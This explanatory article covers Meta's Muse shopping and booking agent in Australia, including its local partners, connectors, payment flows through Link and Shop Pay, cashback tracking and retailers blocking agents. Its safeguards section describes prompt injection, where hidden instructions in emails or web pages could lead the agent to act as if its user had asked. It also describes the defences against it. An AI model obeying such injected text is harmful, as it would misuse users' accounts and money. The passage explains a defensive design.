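# Australian services connected to Meta's Muse agent: shopping, property, design, fitness and tickets

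## What Muse is and how it connects to other services

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Users write to it in everyday language, and it does tasks for them in other companies' software, such as finding a flight, booking a table or paying for a pair of shoes. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Australia on 18 November 2026. For the Australian release, it named nine local partners, including the design company Canva, the retailer Kogan and the ticket seller Ticketek. What Muse can do with each partner depends mostly on the connector that links it to the partner's service and on how much access the user grants.

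### Agents and chatbots

An AI agent runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot but can also operate other software. A chatbot only returns text, so someone who asks it for a Thai restaurant with a free table on Friday may get some good names but then has to open a booking site, check the times and type in a phone number. An agent can open the site, fill in the form and submit it. It takes one step, reads the result and chooses the next, so a one-line request can lead to dozens of actions that the user never spelled out. An agent's errors also cause more trouble than a chatbot's, because it might book the wrong night.

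Meta promotes Muse as an agent that carries out tasks for the user. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's launch announcement, lists sending email, booking travel, filling in forms and negotiating, for example to get more for a used car or lower a bill. According to Meta, Muse also keeps working after the user closes the app and makes suggestions unprompted, for instance by turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Meta still offers its earlier chatbot, Meta AI. iPhone in Canada (2026) describes Meta AI as the companion for chat, voice and smart glasses, and Muse as the product that connects to email, calendars and health data and acts on them.

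Muse is for people aged 18 and over (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). It launched on iPhones, Android phones, the web and WhatsApp, and a Mac version followed on 17 September. In *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1*, the newsletter writer Dominguez (2026) cites an outside estimate that Muse had 642,000 daily users on US phones after 12 days, compared with 231,000 for ChatGPT at the same point in its mobile launch.

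Meta uses the Muse name for both its language models and the agent. The agent launched with the Muse Spark model, which Meta first released in April 2026. Fortune (2026) judged its benchmark results at the time competitive but not dominant. Version 1.3 came out six days before the agent, and Meta claimed significant gains in coding and agentic tasks, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). By mid-October, Meta had a newer set of models, Muse Wonder. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes them as helping agents remember details and work through complex tasks. It is unclear whether Meta has moved the agent onto them.

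### A restaurant booking, step by step

OpenTable, an online reservation service, was among the connectors available at the US launch, according to Dominguez. A dinner booking through it illustrates the order in which the parts of the system are meant to work. The sequence here is pieced together from descriptions of Muse, not taken from a particular booking.

The user writes a request such as "dinner for four on Friday, near the office, one vegetarian". Muse can add details from earlier conversations, such as a friend's dietary restrictions. It then "builds an action plan", which it can do for any goal or task, according to Meta marketing quoted in The National (2026). For a dinner, it might plan to check the user's calendar, search for restaurants, compare available times, book a table and add the booking to the calendar.

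Muse then has to connect to the reservation system. If the user has connected OpenTable, Muse can query it directly for a table for four. Where a service has no connector, Dominguez reports, Muse can set up its own link using credentials that the user supplies and the service's public API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets one program request data or actions from another. If neither option is available, Muse uses the website through its built-in browser, clicking and typing much as a person would. Koh (2026) notes in *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* that the user can stop Muse and take over the browser at any time.

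Muse seems to be meant to ask for approval before it books a restaurant table. Meta's usual examples of sensitive actions are sending an email and making a purchase, and a free reservation is arguably neither. But the App Store description, as iPhone in Canada summarises it, includes booking dinners among the things Muse does "always with your approval".

Once the user agrees, Muse sends the booking if Sentinel, the separate Meta system that governs Muse's internet access, allows the request. Muse then tells the user the restaurant and time, and the action goes into an audit trail that the user can inspect. If Friday is full, Muse should be able to keep looking in the background and message the user when a table becomes available.

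Koh tested Muse for The Straits Times in Singapore. Muse easily made a restaurant reservation but failed to cancel it, because it tried to log in to a nonexistent account on the booking platform Chope. It also recommended a restaurant that had recently closed, because Google's information was out of date. Chope is not among the Singapore partners that Koh lists, so Muse was presumably using its browser. A connector links a booking to the user's existing account, which should prevent that login failure.

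### What a connector is

A connector is a link between Muse and an outside service that lets Muse read that service's information or act in it. Before it works, the service has to provide a way for Muse to connect, and the user has to link an account and choose what Muse may do there. A company listed as a partner may not have its connector ready, and the listing doesn't mean that a user has linked an account. Koh reports that users in Singapore would be able to connect the shopping apps Shopee and Lazada, the ride-hailing app Grab and several travel companies "progressively", meaning that some links would arrive after launch day.

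The US connectors at launch were mostly for managing a person's own information. Dominguez lists Gmail, Outlook, Google Calendar and Google Docs; the bank-data service Plaid; the health and fitness companies Function Health, Withings and Peloton; and a few others, including Spotify and OpenTable, but no retailers. Facebook, Instagram and Threads link through Meta's own account system.

On 18 September 2026, Meta began letting any outside developer with an API apply to link their app to Muse. Until then, Muse could use a service that Meta had not linked only through the service's public API or website. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the developer's part as "You bring the API", with Meta supplying the agent, the browser and the knowledge of what the user wants. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands Muse agent connections, launches Muse for Mac*, explains that developers who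 apply may get a place in the Muse directory, after which users can connect their accounts.

Meta reviews each submission in three steps, and Stripe's Link service handles payments, according to Dominguez. As of 22 September, Meta had not published a fee, a revenue share or a software development kit (the ready-made code that platforms usually give developers). A company building a connector that month therefore did not know what Meta might later charge for the traffic.

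Meta does not seem to have said publicly which technical standard the connectors use. The obvious candidate is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created MCP, according to its page *What is MCP?*. It lists the services that work with Claude in a directory much like Meta's. Meta also offers app developers MCP access to its tools, with separate permissions for reading and managing, but that is a different product. The phrase "You bring the API" fits MCP and an ordinary web API equally well.

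Anthropic's requirements for Claude connectors give some idea of what a submission can involve. A connector that acts on a user's account must use OAuth 2.0, a common sign-in standard that lets people grant an app access without giving it their password. Every tool needs a label that marks it as read-only or destructive. The developer must also supply documentation, a privacy policy, a support contact and an icon, and test each tool in Claude before submitting. Meta may well ask for something similar, since Muse also has to distinguish reading from acting, but its requirements could differ.

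Muse can in principle use its browser on sites whose owners haven't agreed to this, but the owners can block it. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site in September, citing data security, and Koh names JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and Amtrak among the other companies that block outside agents. Besides being convenient, a connector shows that the company that built it has agreed to give Muse access.

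### The safeguards as Meta describes them

An agent that can read someone's email and spend their money is an attractive target for attackers, and Meta emphasised security at its launch. *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, by Meta vice-president Sheasha (2026), is the company's main technical account and explains how the system works to help readers judge how much to trust it. The details that follow are mostly Meta's claims about its own product.

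Each user's Muse runs on Muse Secure VM. A virtual machine (VM) is a computer simulated in software, which shares hardware with others but behaves as if it were separate. This one holds the agent, the user's data and the credentials for connected services, and Meta says that no other user's agent can reach it. In September, Meta announced a further version for later in the year, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt everything with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can access what is stored in the standard version.

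Sentinel is a second agent on the same machine as Muse, and Meta says it keeps the two separate at the system level. Muse's actions reach the internet only if Sentinel approves them, and Sentinel asks the user for permission when necessary. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, Sentinel distinguishes read access from write access, so looking up a price and placing an order are different kinds of request.

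A separate gatekeeper is useful because language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a product page. The agent may follow them as though they came from its user. If that happens to Muse, Sentinel can still block the resulting action. Dominguez describes two other defences against these attacks. Approval requests appear on cards outside the chat, where injected text cannot fake or dismiss them. The email connector also removes one-time codes, password-reset links and login links before a message gets to Muse, which makes it harder for an attacker to use the agent to take over the user's other accounts.

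Meta acknowledges in its security post, which Dominguez quotes, that prompt injection "remains an open problem in the industry", and it offers up to US$130,000 to anyone who demonstrates a successful prompt injection attack against Muse. It has also said that Muse meets the minimum safety threshold for release but can still make mistakes, according to ChannelNews's *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*.

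Passwords and payment details go into secure storage. Meta says Muse can use them without seeing them, including passwords a person types into the built-in browser. Presumably another part of the system fills in the login, so the password never enters the text the model processes. Similarly, purchases through Link replace the real card number with a single-use virtual card.

Users also choose which services to connect and can disconnect them at any time. Under read-only access, Koh explains, Muse cannot send messages, modify files or make a purchase. For email, users can let Muse only read messages or send them as well. Read-only access is less flexible than approval but safer, because it blocks certain actions in advance, whereas approval relies on the user to check each request properly, even if it is the tenth that day. In the dinner example, read-only access would let Muse find the free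 table and leave the booking to the user.

### What it costs

Muse is free up to a weekly usage limit, which Meta says is enough for most of what people need. Heavier users can pay US$20 or US$100 a month, according to a Reuters report that ChannelNews cites. The limits are measured in tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes and generates. Dominguez puts the free allowance at about 100 million tokens a week, a figure from Zuckerberg, not Meta's documentation. The US$20 plan, Power, raises it to 500 million and the US$100 plan, Maximum, to 3 billion. Browser tasks probably use up the allowance faster than connector tasks because the model has to process whole web pages. Even free users must enter a payment card when they sign up.

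The paid plans cost between S$22 and S$139 in Singapore, according to Koh. There seems to be no published price in Australian dollars. ChannelNews, an Australian trade publication, gave only the US prices when it covered the American launch. Converting those would give a rough guide at best, because Meta apparently sets its prices country by country. The most expensive plan costs about six times as much as the cheapest in Singapore, compared with five times in the United States.

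## The Australian launch and the order of the rollout

Muse became available to Australian adults on 18 November 2026, when it was still 17 November at Meta's headquarters in California. Meta said that the nine local partners' features would arrive progressively, some after launch day. It seems to have given no dates for individual partners and no order for their release. An Australian who installed Muse that week could expect to connect Gmail or OpenTable, but could not tell from the announcement whether Kogan or Ticketek would work yet.

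### What Australians could use at launch

Dynamic Business, an Australian publication for business owners, lists launch versions for iPhones, Android phones, the web and Mac computers, with Meta's AI glasses "coming soon" (*Your next customer might be an AI agent with a budget*). That could mean a wait of some months, since Meta expected the UK glasses version "in the months ahead" when Muse launched there six days later (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK*).

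It is less clear whether Australians can use Muse inside WhatsApp, as Americans can. Faisal lists WhatsApp for the UK, but Dynamic Business doesn't mention it for Australia. It may still be available there, since Faisal's UK list also leaves out an existing option, the Mac app, which had existed since September.

Two features that need no outside company were live from the start. Users can speak with Muse in real time on a phone, the web or a Mac. In Spaces, they can describe an idea and have Muse build a custom page for it, such as a shopping hub.

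Australians also got general connectors, which link Muse to international services. Those for personal information and bookings are Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Contacts, Instagram and OpenTable. Instagram, Facebook and Threads connect automatically if the user keeps the accounts together in Meta's Accounts Centre. The shopping connectors are Shopify, whose software runs merchants' online stores, and two payment services, Stripe Link and Shop Pay. The Ticketmaster connector lets users find concerts and sports events and compare tickets and seats.

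Gmail, Google Calendar and OpenTable date from the US launch. Ticketmaster signed up within days, as Schwenger (2026) reported on 11 September in *Ticketmaster wird erster Musikpartner für Metas KI-Agenten*. Dynamic Business's list of Australian connectors omits others from the US launch, such as Outlook and Plaid. Meta may have left them out of its launch material for brevity, or they may not be available in Australia.

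For small Australian shops, Shopify is probably the most important connection. Muse can search for products from Shopify merchants and, with the user's approval, take the chosen items through checkout. A shop that already uses Shopify might therefore sell to Muse users without building its own connector or appearing on Meta's list of partners. That could suit businesses that are wary of AI. Dynamic Business cites a National AI Centre survey in which 43% of small and medium-sized Australian businesses reported some use of AI between December 2025 and February 2026. The centre described more complex uses, including agents, as largely untapped. Among the businesses with no plans to adopt AI, around 65% cited distrust of its decisions or a strong preference for human control. These figures are only a loose guide, because a business that refuses to use AI may still be happy to take an order from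 a customer's agent.

Meta says Australians can use the general connectors, but a test in Australia would be better evidence. The closest test is Koh's trial in Singapore. Muse found an upcoming overseas trip in Koh's iPhone calendar and, without being asked, pointed out the destination's visa rules for business travel and the digital arrival card it required. It also monitored the weather forecast and sent reminders to bring an umbrella. The trial shows that Muse can read a calendar and use it to give useful help, but it did not involve the Google Calendar connector, and Koh did not describe a purchase.

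### The nine local partners

Meta's nine partners cover shopping, property, design, fitness and events. In the table, "announced" means that Meta has named the company as a partner but there is no firm evidence of a working connection in Australia. The tasks come mostly from statements the companies' executives gave for the launch, some of which are vague.

| Partner | Sector | Announced task | Status in Australia |
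|---|---|---|---|
| Canva | Design software | Making invitations, social media posts and slide decks | Announced, for Muse users worldwide |
| Domain | Property listings | Finding homes and suburb information | Announced |
| Kogan | Online retail | Comparing products on features and price | Announced |
| MECCA | Beauty retail | Discovering beauty products | Announced |
| Officeworks | Office and school supplies | Finding products, in general terms | Announced, possibly a later arrival |
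| realestate.com.au | Property listings | Finding homes to buy or rent | Announced, probably live |
| ShopBack | Cashback rewards | Shopping through ShopBack | Announced, and live in Singapore |
| SWEAT | Fitness app | Presumably workouts; its launch statement names no task | Announced |
| Ticketek | Event tickets | Finding and booking events | Announced |

Canva differs from the other eight because its connection extends to Muse users worldwide. It has customers in many countries, whereas Domain's listings would be of little use to most people outside Australia. Canva may therefore be grouped with the Australian partners because its head office is in Sydney, and its timing need not depend on the Australian rollout. Faisal names Spotify and OpenTable as global services that worked with Muse at the UK launch and does not mention Canva. This is weak evidence that Canva was still to come on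 24 November, since Faisal probably gave only a couple of examples.

Meta's word "progressively" does not establish when the other eight became available. Some features were presumably ready at launch and others were to follow, but Meta did not say which. Its list is in roughly alphabetical order, so it does not indicate the order of the rollout either.

### Clues in the partners' statements

Which connections were already working can only be inferred from the executives' wording. The strongest hint comes from Jonathan Swift, chief product officer of REA Group, the company behind realestate.com.au, who said, "Now, Australians looking to buy or rent can find their next home" with Muse's help. This suggests that the connection worked on 18 November, although companies write such statements in advance and "now" could refer to Muse's arrival in Australia rather than a finished connector. REA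 Group does not seem to have clarified this since.

Officeworks, by contrast, may well be one of the later services to launch. Its chief customer officer, Andy Mossop, was "looking forward to exploring" how AI could make products easier to find, and a company with a finished connector would be unlikely to put it that way.

The remaining statements are less clear about whether each service was already live. Domain said that Muse "can help" people begin a property search, and MECCA said that the partnership "gives us another way" to help customers discover products. Both use the present tense, but so does most marketing, so the wording doesn't settle whether either service was available. ShopBack's chief product officer, Justin Lee, said that the company goes where its members shop, "and now that includes their AI agent", which might describe either a live product or a strategy. Kogan's statement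 is about why comparison shopping suits Kogan. Ticketek's is about what easier booking would do for venues, and the company does not appear to have announced a start date since. SWEAT's chief executive talked about the company's own use of AI and new offerings "in the pipeline", but did not say when members could use Muse.

The travel-booking company Agoda announced in a press release in Singapore on 30 October that it was "now available as a connector in Muse". None of the Australian launch statements, including REA Group's, is as direct. Until a partner publishes a similar statement, users will have to check in Muse whether its connector is available.

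### How Singapore and the UK compare

Muse launched in Australia midway through a quick international expansion. Blake (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*, reported the Canadian launch on 18 September, the day it happened. Koh dates it to 8 September, the same day as the American launch, but Blake's report draws on Meta's announcement. Japan followed on 23 October, Singapore on 28 October, then Australia, and then the UK on 24 November. Muse launched in the EU on 7 December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026).

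Singapore's launch is the closest match to Australia's. Koh lists eight services to be connected gradually: ShopBack, Singapore Airlines, Shopee, Lazada, Grab and the travel-booking companies Agoda, Klook and Trip.com. CNA's *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Singapore* (2026) also reports that some connector features would come after launch. Meta used this staged approach in Singapore three weeks before the Australian launch, which suggests that the staging in Australia was not caused by a difficulty with the Australian partners.

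At least two of the eight said they were ready almost immediately. ShopBack announced on launch day that it had connected to Muse, according to FinWave Japan's *ShopBackがMetaのAI「Muse」と接続、シンガポールでキャッシュバック付き買い物支援* (2026). Singapore members who link their accounts can ask for help with travel, shopping and restaurant deals. In a press release two days later, Agoda called itself the first travel platform in the region with an active Muse connector. If that is right, Klook and Trip.com were still not connected on 30 October, though both were on Singapore's list of services. Agoda had an interest in being first, but also a good reason to check what its competitors had done.

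So in Singapore, a partner on Meta's list could have a connector on the first day or at least a few days later. It is unclear how long the slowest partners took. The Singapore launch improves ShopBack's odds in Australia, because the company had a connector three weeks before the Australian launch. It would still have to supply Australian stores and cashback rates, and its October announcement covered only members in Singapore. But adapting a connector should take less work than building one, so ShopBack is a reasonable guess for one of the first Australian partners to go live.

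The UK launch looks quite different at first. Clifton (2026), in *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, calls Muse the first AI agent from a Big Tech company in the country. Faisal lists 15 British partners and describes them as connected from day one:

- The retailers are Marks & Spencer, Debenhams Group, Currys, Argos, Sainsbury's, Ocado Retail, ASOS, JD Sports, LOOKFANTASTIC, Cult Beauty and MyProtein.
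- The travel and transport companies are Trainline, Jet2, easyJet and JustPark.

The one late arrival Faisal mentions is PayPal, which Meta said was coming soon.

In the UK, "connected" covers two arrangements. With some partners, users can link a personal account so that Muse can reorder their usual groceries or pull up a booking. With others, Muse works through the company's website. The second arrangement is much easier to have ready on launch day and may require little more from a partner than allowing Muse to use its site, because Muse already has a browser. Faisal does not say which partners use which arrangement, and appears to have relied on Meta's announcement rather than a test.

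By that looser standard, some Australian partners may also have worked from the first day. Muse could presumably open Kogan's website and compare televisions before any Kogan connector existed, unless Kogan blocked it, which a new launch partner would have little reason to do. A linked account would add things a browser visit cannot easily provide, such as a member's order history or rewards. The UK may therefore have been no further ahead than Australia, and Meta may simply have counted differently. The available reports don't settle this.

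A delay of a few weeks could matter to shoppers. Australia's launch came nine days before Black Friday and the UK's three days before, so a retail connector that arrived in January would miss the busiest shopping period of the year.

The lists also differ in what they cover. Australia has two property sites, which neither Singapore nor the UK has, but no supermarket, airline or travel-booking company. Four of Singapore's eight services are in travel. The lack of travel companies in Australia is odd because, when Meta promoted the launch there, Will Easton, its managing director for Australia and New Zealand, named "planning and booking a holiday" as one of the main uses for Muse. With the connectors known so far, Muse could put the dates in a Google calendar and reserve a restaurant through OpenTable, but it would probably have to use its browser to book flights on the websites of airlines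 that allow it.

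## Shopping through Kogan, MECCA, Officeworks and ShopBack

Kogan, MECCA and Officeworks sell goods, and ShopBack pays its members back part of what they spend at other shops. Meta says Australians will be able to use Muse to buy electronics and appliances from Kogan and beauty products from MECCA, and to compare prices and earn cashback through ShopBack. The four companies promise less in their own launch statements, and none mentions a checkout. Nobody appears to have published a test of a Muse purchase from any of them in Australia.

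### Kogan

Kogan is an online retailer that became known for cheap electronics and appliances. Dynamic Business reports that Kogan's chief marketing officer, Karl Winther, welcomed Muse because agents compare products "on specs, features and price, not hype". His comment covers how Muse would choose a product, but not how the user would pay for it.

Suppose a user wants a 55-inch television for under A$700 that will arrive before Christmas. Muse has to find televisions, drop any that fail a condition and add delivery to each price before ranking the rest. How well it does this depends on how it gets the data. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code on the day of the US launch, found two methods. Muse can browse shops' websites, which Kaziukėnas called slow and fragile, though it works almost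 anywhere. It can also query Shopify's product catalogue, which gives it exact, structured data. A Kogan connector would presumably resemble the catalogue method, with Kogan supplying the prices and stock levels.

Kogan also hosts other sellers on its site, so two listings for the same television can differ in delivery time and who handles returns. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) recommends checking the item, seller and arrival date when Muse presents an order, while changing it only requires editing the basket.

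### MECCA

Meta says people will be able to buy from the beauty chain MECCA through Muse. MECCA's chief loyalty officer, Sarah Kearney, mentioned helping customers "explore and discover beauty" but not placing orders. The statements are compatible, since Muse might find a product through the connector and then pay on MECCA's website, or ordering might come later. Until MECCA says more, it is safer to expect suggestions than a complete purchase.

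Beauty products are also harder for an agent to compare than televisions, because the right choice varies more from buyer to buyer. Foundation has to match the buyer's skin tone, and a moisturiser that suits one person can irritate another. Muse could use information it already has, such as an allergy the user mentioned in an earlier chat or a product video saved on Instagram. Kearney also promised "personalisation", which may mean that MECCA would give Muse access to the past purchases of customers who link an account, so that it could reorder the same shade. This is speculative, but it would explain why the executive in charge of loyalty made the statement.

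### Officeworks

Officeworks, which sells stationery, technology and furniture, has so far committed only to exploring what AI could do. Its launch statement gave preparing for school and running a business as examples of when customers might want help.

Shopping for school supplies looks like a good fit for an agent. A school's list can run to dozens of items with exact descriptions, such as a 96-page exercise book with 8 mm ruling, and matching them to products is tedious but depends little on personal taste. Muse could read the list, find the items and fill a basket for a parent to check. The Australian school year starts in late January or early February, so a connector launched too late for Christmas shopping could still be ready in time. However, Officeworks has not announced such a feature.

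### What a full retail connector does

In October 2026, Muse gained checkout connectors in the United States for Best Buy, Walmart and Sephora. Best Buy sells electronics and appliances, as Kogan does, and Sephora competes with MECCA in Australia, so these connectors are the best available guide to what Meta might be planning for its Australian retailers.

With a connector that includes checkout, Muse looks up the shop's products and prices, adds the chosen item to a basket, asks the user to approve the total and places the order through the connection. With a search-only connector, Muse could find the same products, but the user, or Muse in its browser, would have to pay on the shop's website. MECCA's statement fits a search-only connector, while Meta's description of buying from MECCA suggests one with checkout.

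A connector may also give Muse access to a customer's account. Not every UK partner offers this, so customers can't tell from Meta's list how much of their shopping history Muse can see, as GeekRadar notes. Neither Kogan nor MECCA has said which records it would share, so Australians will need to check when they link an account with either company.

In an early US test, before the October connectors launched, *PYMNTS* found that none of Muse's three purchases went through, even though Muse used Link, the payment service Meta had chosen for it. Ordering the same toilet paper directly on Amazon took under 30 seconds. PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* also reports that setting up the agent took longer than the task. A checkout connector should remove some of these obstacles, because Muse no longer has to work through a website designed for people. But the failed purchases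 are a good reason to wait for a test of the Australian connectors before relying on them for a Christmas present.

### How Muse pays

Neither Meta nor the four partners have said whether the local connectors use Stripe's Link or Shopify's Shop Pay, the two digital wallets on Meta's Australian list. Kogan could instead charge a card saved in the customer's Kogan account, or send the customer to its website to pay. Even if the connectors use neither wallet, Muse might use one on a shop's website if the shop accepts it.

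With Link, a purchase on an ordinary website should go as follows, according to Link's help page and Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers:

1. The user tells Muse what to buy. Muse finds the product, adds it to the shop's basket and goes to the checkout.
2. Muse sends Link a spend request, which gives the shop, the maximum amount and a description of the purchase.
3. The user approves or refuses the request with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device). A password isn't enough.
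4. Link places a hold for the approved amount on the user's own card and gives Muse a single-use virtual card.
5. Muse enters the virtual card's details at the checkout and places the order. The user then pays the final price, which may be lower than the approved amount.

Muse can search for products and add them to the basket without the user's approval. According to PPC Land, Meta's designers wanted Muse to stop only before actions that are hard to undo, because they feared that people who saw a prompt at every step would learn to approve everything.

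Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Link can restrict the virtual card to a particular amount, currency and merchant, so a stolen card number would be of little use. But the restrictions don't cover the product. As GeekRadar points out, an agent can order the wrong shoe size at the correct price. The user might notice the mistake in the spend request's description, but Muse writes that description, so it could contain the same misunderstanding. Link treats approval as consent to the amount only and holds users responsible for what their agents buy.

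More than a million businesses accept Link directly, and Stripe says Muse can check out there without a virtual card, using the payment method saved in the user's wallet. On supported checkout pages, the agent enters a temporary payment token in a special field. The token also supplies the billing and delivery addresses, so the agent has fewer fields to fill in and fewer chances to make a mistake.

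Shop Pay uses details the shopper has already saved with Shopify. The purchase takes place inside the Muse app, according to RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent*. Purva (2026), in *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts*, reports that Shopify makes merchants' products available to Meta by default, but merchants can withdraw them or require customers to pay on the merchant's own site. Shopify announced Shop Pay support at the US launch, when Meta still described it as coming soon.

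Whether Australians can use Link with Muse is less certain. Despite Meta's listing, Link's help page restricts its agent wallet to accounts created in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore, and changing the address on an existing account makes no difference. The help page may be out of date. Stripe's developer guide seems to be, as it still lists only the United States and Canada. If the help page is current, Australians would have to use Shop Pay or pay on the shop's website themselves.

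For users who do have Link, the service caps how much an agent can spend. Users cannot raise the cap, so a large purchase such as a refrigerator might exceed it. Approval requests also expire, though Link's help page gives the deadline as 30 minutes in one place and 10 in another. Stripe's guide gives 30 minutes but also describes a tool that stops waiting after 10 by default, which may explain the discrepancy. Responding within 10 minutes should meet either deadline.

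Meta has also advertised free purchase protection through Link, including cover for lost or damaged items and for price drops. When PPC Land checked the terms in September, it found limits in British pounds, such as £500 for damage, loss or theft, although Muse was then available only in the United States. Australians may want to check the Australian terms before relying on this cover.

### When the price changes after approval

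In an invented example, someone in Cairns asks Muse for a coffee machine, and Muse finds one for A$399 plus A$12 delivery. The user approves the total of A$411 through Link. At the last step of checkout, the shop recalculates delivery as A$30, which brings the total to A$429, A$18 more than the user approved.

The virtual card covers only A$411, so the shop's attempt to charge A$429 should fail. Muse then needs a new approval. It can change the existing request to A$429 and send it back to the user, who sees the full total and not just the A$18 increase. If the user agrees, Link tries to raise the hold on the user's card. Stripe warns that this doesn't always work. If it fails, Muse has to cancel the request and create another. If the user refuses, Muse can look for a cheaper machine or abandon the purchase.

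Such price changes are not unusual, because some checkouts show the delivery charge or tax only after the customer enters card details. Advertised prices in Australia normally include the goods and services tax (GST), so delivery is the more likely cause there.

The protection depends on the amount in the original request. Link describes this amount as a maximum, so an agent could ask for A$430 to leave room for changes, and a A$429 charge would then go through without a second approval. Meta does not seem to have said whether Muse adds such a margin. The user can check by comparing the amount in the request with the price in the basket.

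With Shop Pay, the A$429 order should also need the user's consent, because Meta says every purchase requires separate approval. But Stripe's rules for raising a hold apply only to Link, and Shop Pay may handle the change differently.

A failed payment can also lead to a duplicate order. Approval does not guarantee that the shop received the money or created an order, so Link tells users to check their order history before they approve another request for the same item. As a further safeguard, Stripe lets developers use an idempotency key, a unique code for one intended purchase. If the agent sends the same request twice with the same key, Link returns its original response instead of creating a second request. It is not publicly known whether Muse uses these keys.

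### ShopBack and cashback

ShopBack is a Singapore-based cashback company. *ShopBack*, a company profile from May 2026, puts the company's network at more than 20,000 merchants in 13 markets. When a member buys something through a ShopBack link, the shop pays ShopBack a commission, and ShopBack passes part of it to the member. If a shop paid 5% on a A$400 purchase, for example, ShopBack would receive A$20 and could give the member A$12 (3%) and keep A$8.

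The shop pays only if it can tell that ShopBack sent the customer. On the web, cashback sites generally track this with a link that contains a code for the member's visit. The shop or its advertising partner stores the code in the browser, often in a small file called a cookie. When the customer pays, the shop's website reports the order with the code, so ShopBack can match the order to the member. The member usually has to wait for the money because the shop first needs to know that they won't return the item.

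An agent can easily break this chain. For a purchase to count, Muse would generally have to:

- open the shop through ShopBack's link, with the right member's account connected;
- keep the tracking code until it has paid, which usually means staying in the same browser session;
- avoid opening another company's referral link on the way, since shops often credit the last one; and
- follow the terms of the offer, which may exclude certain products or discount codes.

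People forget these steps too, but the way an agent shops could make the problem worse. Muse might compare prices on Monday, wait for the user's approval and buy on Tuesday in a new session. It might also try a discount code from another website, saving the user A$5 but costing them A$12 in cashback.

Connectors with checkout could also disrupt cashback tracking. If Muse orders directly through a Kogan connector or Shop Pay, it may not open the web page where the tracking code would normally be stored. The order would then have to include the code, and both companies would need to support that. The Kogan and ShopBack connectors therefore may not work together, even if ShopBack offers cashback at Kogan.

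ShopBack has not publicly explained how its Muse connector tracks purchases. Its chief product officer, Justin Lee, has acknowledged the general difficulty, saying that the web was built "for people to read, not for agents to act on". Another cashback technology company, Wildfire, has tried to solve it by adding tracked links where shoppers make decisions. According to MediaPost's *AI Shopping Assistant Links Cashback Rewards Programs*, Wildfire's browser extension recognises product links in places such as AI tools, offers a link that earns cashback and displays the amount. ShopBack could similarly give Muse a tracked link for each product, but Muse would have to use that link and preserve its tracking code.

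Cashback also complicates price comparisons. If one shop sells a vacuum cleaner for A$400 with 3% cashback and another sells it for A$395 without any, both with free delivery, the first is A$7 cheaper after the A$12 cashback.

| Offer | Paid at checkout | Cashback | Final cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A$400, cashback recorded | A$400 | A$12 | A$388 |
| A$400, cashback not recorded | A$400 | A$0 | A$400 |
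| A$395, no cashback | A$395 | A$0 | A$395 |

The A$400 offer is A$7 cheaper if the cashback arrives and A$5 more expensive if it doesn't. It is cheaper on average only if the chance of receiving the cashback is above 5 in 12, or about 42%. A reliable tracking system would easily exceed that, but an agent that often loses the code might not. Some shoppers would also rather save A$5 now than A$12 in a few months.

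An agent that ranks offers by the price at checkout would pick the A$395 vacuum cleaner. To find the offer that is cheaper after cashback, it needs the current cashback rate and terms, which ShopBack could supply through its connector. But ShopBack earns commission only from shops in its network, so its price comparison might leave out the shop with the A$395 offer. Asking Muse to search beyond ShopBack as well could help users find the lowest price.

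### Why some shops block agents

Kogan expects to gain from agents because, in Winther's words, "the more people compare, the more customers we win". This makes sense for a retailer that competes on price. A shopper in a hurry may buy from the first familiar website, but an agent can check ten shops and find that Kogan is A$30 cheaper. But Winther gave no sales figures to support the claim, and agents would also send customers elsewhere when Kogan is more expensive.

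Shops that compete on advice, presentation or habit have less reason to be enthusiastic, since much of what they offer doesn't appear in a table of prices and features, but they may still need to adapt. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reports that some retail experts see shopping agents as a "natural evolution from search". If they are right, a shop that blocks agents could eventually lose as many customers as it would by disappearing from Google. Dynamic Business suggests that small retailers may need clearer product details and more accurate prices, though it presents this as its own view, not advice from Meta or the partners.

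Amazon said it blocked Muse for data security. An agent that signs in as a customer can see personal information such as addresses and past orders, and Amazon cannot control how another company's agent stores or uses that information. Koh also cites commercial conflicts of interest as a reason large companies block agents. One likely conflict for Amazon is advertising. Brands pay Amazon to show their products prominently, and that placement is worth less if an agent ignores the advertisements and goes straight to the best match.

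Amazon took action against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity in late 2025, but in April 2026 it joined a council that helps steer the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that lets agents buy from shops. Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined at the same time, PPC Land reports. Amazon may therefore be willing to accept agents if it has more say over the terms.

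Even shops that want agents' business may struggle to tell them from unwanted bots. An agent that types card details into a form can look like a fraudulent bot, and one that reads hundreds of product pages can look like a competitor copying prices. PPC Land cites an estimate that 53% of web requests come from automated software. Kaziukėnas predicts that most website operators will block agents from browsing their sites, and argues that agents will need purpose-built connections. UCP is one option, but a scan of more than three million websites in May 2026 found only 26 with the necessary files. A connector for Muse lets a shop know which requests come from Muse, but other agents would each need their own.

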